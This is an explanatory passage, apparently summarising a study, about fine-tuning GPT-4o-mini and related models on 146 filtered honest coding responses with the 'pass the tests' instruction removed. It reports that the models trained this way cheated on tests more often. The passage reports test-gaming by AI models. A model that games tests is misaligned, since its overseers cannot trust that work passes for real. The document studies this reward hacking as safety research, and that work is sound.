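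The researchers then built a training set with no cheating in it. They sampled ten responses per problem to find honest ones, removed any remaining cheats with a language-model judge, and inspected the results by hand. This left 146 examples. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples, using prompts that no longer included the instruction to pass the tests.

The trained model cheated more on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. Training on the same honest examples with the instruction left in the prompts made the model cheat less.

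The model trained without the instruction cheated nearly as often as one trained only on cheating responses. But the second model's training prompts had asked it to cheat, so it may have learned to cheat mainly when asked, which makes the comparison less striking.

This probably happened because the examples included the model's reasoning as well as its answers. The model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning texts, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. Training without the instruction taught the model to think about the tests unprompted. The researchers didn't train a model on the answers alone, which would have tested this explanation directly.

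The researchers trained other models on the same examples. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had already cheated often, cheated less. In every case, deleting the instruction led to more cheating than leaving it in. The researchers tested only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they don't think the mechanism explains why leading models cheat today.

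An auditor who rechecked all 146 answers would have found every label correct. If the transcript recorded the exact prompts used for generation and for training, the auditor would also have noticed the deleted instruction. They would still have had to test the trained model to find out what difference the deletion made.
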